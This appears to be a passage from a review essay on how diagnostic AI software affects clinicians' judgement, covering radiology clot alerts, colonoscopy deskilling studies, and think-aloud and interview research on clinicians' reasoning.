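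Repeat scans provide only weak evidence about whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients with an initial scan read by the software, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected an alert on the first scan in only about 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software both found a clot in about 8 of the 26, and neither found one in about 17. The radiologist may have missed the 8 clots on the first scan, or they may have formed since.

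In roughly 48 patients, only the radiologist found a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, neither reader found a clot in about 26 of these patients. Treatment could have dissolved those clots, so the radiologists were not necessarily wrong the first time.

Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the rollout to 5.1% afterwards, while deaths within a year barely changed. This raw comparison is also poor evidence about the software, because the later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout to estimate the software's effect on patients.

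### Hovering over the alert

The software also logged when a radiologist moved the pointer over the image that had triggered an alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Group | Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive readings |
|---|---|---|
| Hovered least | 8% | 81% |
| Second | 18% | 88% |
| Third | 26% | 91% |
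| Hovered most | 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who hovered least and those who hovered most rejected the same share of alerts. The researchers suggest that the first group relied on their own reading instead of the software, while the second examined the software's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

Hovering over the preview is a rough sign of whether a radiologist reconsidered or deferred. A radiologist can check the suspicious artery on the scan itself without opening the preview, or bypass the software and still read the scan carefully. The log records every hover as one minute long, so a glance and a close look appear the same in it. A radiologist may also open the preview because they already disagree with the software and want to see what it marked.

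Each group contained only about 38 radiologists, and some had very few alerts. In the full comparison of radiologists, the 44 who read the fewest scans read 300 between them, which would produce about 30 alerts. A radiologist who received two alerts and rejected one counts as rejecting half. These small counts probably exaggerate the reported differences between radiologists, some of whom appear to reject half of all alerts while others accept nearly every one.

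An independent diagnosis would help here too, by showing whether the alerts rejected by the radiologists who hovered most were mostly false alarms, as they should be if those radiologists were checking effectively. It would also help interpret the finding that experience made no clear difference to how often radiologists agreed with the software. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, experience mattered mainly when the advice was wrong, and the hospital records do not show when the software was wrong.

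### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Researchers can also study a machine's influence by seeing how clinicians perform without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors found adenomas when this software was off.

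Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to it. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

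Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later procedures.

With the software off, a doctor has no output to copy or reject, so any real fall in performance must come from how the doctor searches or judges what is on the screen. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera behind the folds of the bowel and watch the moving picture closely. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box may do this less actively. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with such software.

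The paper's title refers to "deskilling", but reduced attention is a more plausible cause than lost skill. The doctors had about 28 years' experience on average, and the researchers rule out other changes over time partly by arguing that such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much over a few months. That argument also makes it unlikely that the software eroded those skills so quickly. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so any extra misses were probably among less dangerous growths.

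### What else changed in Poland

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test whether they hurried.

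The results with the software on also give reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, below the 28.4% they achieved before they had the software. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, similar software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without the software. Reliance on the software could also have done so, but only if its effect outweighed the software's usual benefit while the software was running.

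Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, since it was largest at the centres with the highest initial detection rates.

If the effect is real, it could bias randomised trials of such software. Doctors in these trials often work both with and without it. If using the software makes them less attentive when they work without it, the comparison group will do worse than normal and the software will seem more useful than it is.

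In their published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this safe as long as doctors can still cope when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without the software, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their answer, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

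### Later studies of unaided performance

Sánchez's review found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and later studies have not reproduced the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

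| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last stages. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower at the end, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate therefore seems unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

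The doctors in Norway stopped using the software before the final stage, while those in Poland kept alternating between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The study counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a drop in attention that affected only smaller ones.

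The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months separated their first and last stages, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Polish design because it measured unaided procedures while the software remained in use at the same centre. The centre had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Over three years, detection without the software did not decline, and it improved among doctors whose detection rates had been high at the start. This is some evidence that alternating between aided and unaided procedures is not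 harmful in itself. But doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, and the research team included developers of the software.

All the Polish doctors were highly experienced, so their results give no direct evidence about trainees, although an editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, contrasts the two studies and describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at six doctors after their training and reported better quality in the later work of those who had trained with the software, but six doctors are too few to show that the software was the reason.

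The timing of the machine's help may also affect what clinicians learn. In the Kenyan clinics, where clinicians' first entries improved over time, the software commented on work the clinician had already done. Colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still searching, taking over part of the search. A trial could test whether timing matters by randomly assigning doctors to see the marks during each procedure or to review missed growths afterwards, then comparing the two groups with the software off. Recording inspection times and eye movements would show whether any difference came from how the doctors searched.

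### Watching clinicians reason

Researchers cannot see clinicians' reasoning in logs or detection rates, so some watch clinicians at work or ask them to think aloud. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. In all three, the tools often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

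Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the tool's results in their final judgements. They interrogated the tool by working out how its result related to what they knew and could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and generally left the tool's results out of their decisions. This fits the idea that bypassing and active checking are separate habits, and suggests that a whole department can share a habit. Radiologists in all three departments felt uncertain, which shows that uncertainty alone does not make people reconsider.

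Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, studied how physicians reason when an AI's advice may be wrong. Their experiments included 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians, who made more mistakes with wrong advice than with no advice. The researchers traced many of these mistakes to poor monitoring of either the system or the physician's own reasoning. For example, a physician who monitors only the system may distrust it on a certain kind of scan but never reconsider their own reasons for ruling out a clot.

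Experience seems to affect how clinicians use an aid. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, worked with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their system, AICare, charts changes in a patient's risk, lists the factors behind each prediction and uses a language model to write a recommendation. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and tried to find faults in the system's logic. Junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it mainly to organise their own analysis.

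The clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding with AICare, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. Greater confidence without greater accuracy can make a clinician less likely to reconsider a diagnosis. The researchers had built the system and studied it in arranged sessions, so the senior clinicians may have challenged it more than they would on a busy ward.

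Asking clinicians to think aloud can also reveal responses that counting changed decisions would miss. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to talk through real sepsis cases while using an AI that recommended doses of fluid and of drugs to raise blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored the AI throughout, some accepted part of its advice in every decision, and some either took or rejected each recommendation whole. Others negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another. A doctor might give the recommended fluid but hold back the drug until the fluid's effect was clear. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI without changing how often they followed its recommendations.

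### What self-report can establish

Interviews and spoken reasoning can show which facts a clinician knowingly considered, what information they thought the machine had, and why they dismissed its judgement. If a clinician mentions a swollen leg before changing a diagnosis, that is good evidence that they used that fact. These methods can also reveal practical causes, such as an alert that arrives too late, which a researcher might otherwise mistake for distrust.

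A clinician's failure to mention something is weaker evidence, because experienced clinicians do much of their work too quickly to describe. They may also notice an abnormality without being aware of it, as the radiologists in DiGirolamo and colleagues' study may have done. Clinicians may also give a sensible reason they thought of only after deciding. Speaking aloud to a researcher can make them more careful, so the method may show more reconsidering than happens in ordinary work.

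General attitudes toward AI are an even poorer guide to its influence on clinicians. Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues surveyed 498 German physicians in 2021 and early 2022 for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025). Nearly 95% were interested in AI, but 67% had never used it professionally, so most could describe only their expectations. Gaube and colleagues' experiment with radiologists showed that even clinicians' ratings of advice they have just used can be a poor guide to its influence.

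Researchers can check some stated reasons against other records. If a radiologist rejects a clot alert, saying the dark patch is a blur caused by the patient's breathing, an independent specialist can check the scan for such a blur. An eye tracker could show whether the radiologist looked at that patch after the alert appeared. A reason that passes both checks could still have come to mind after the decision, but it would be much better evidence of reconsidering than the rejection alone.
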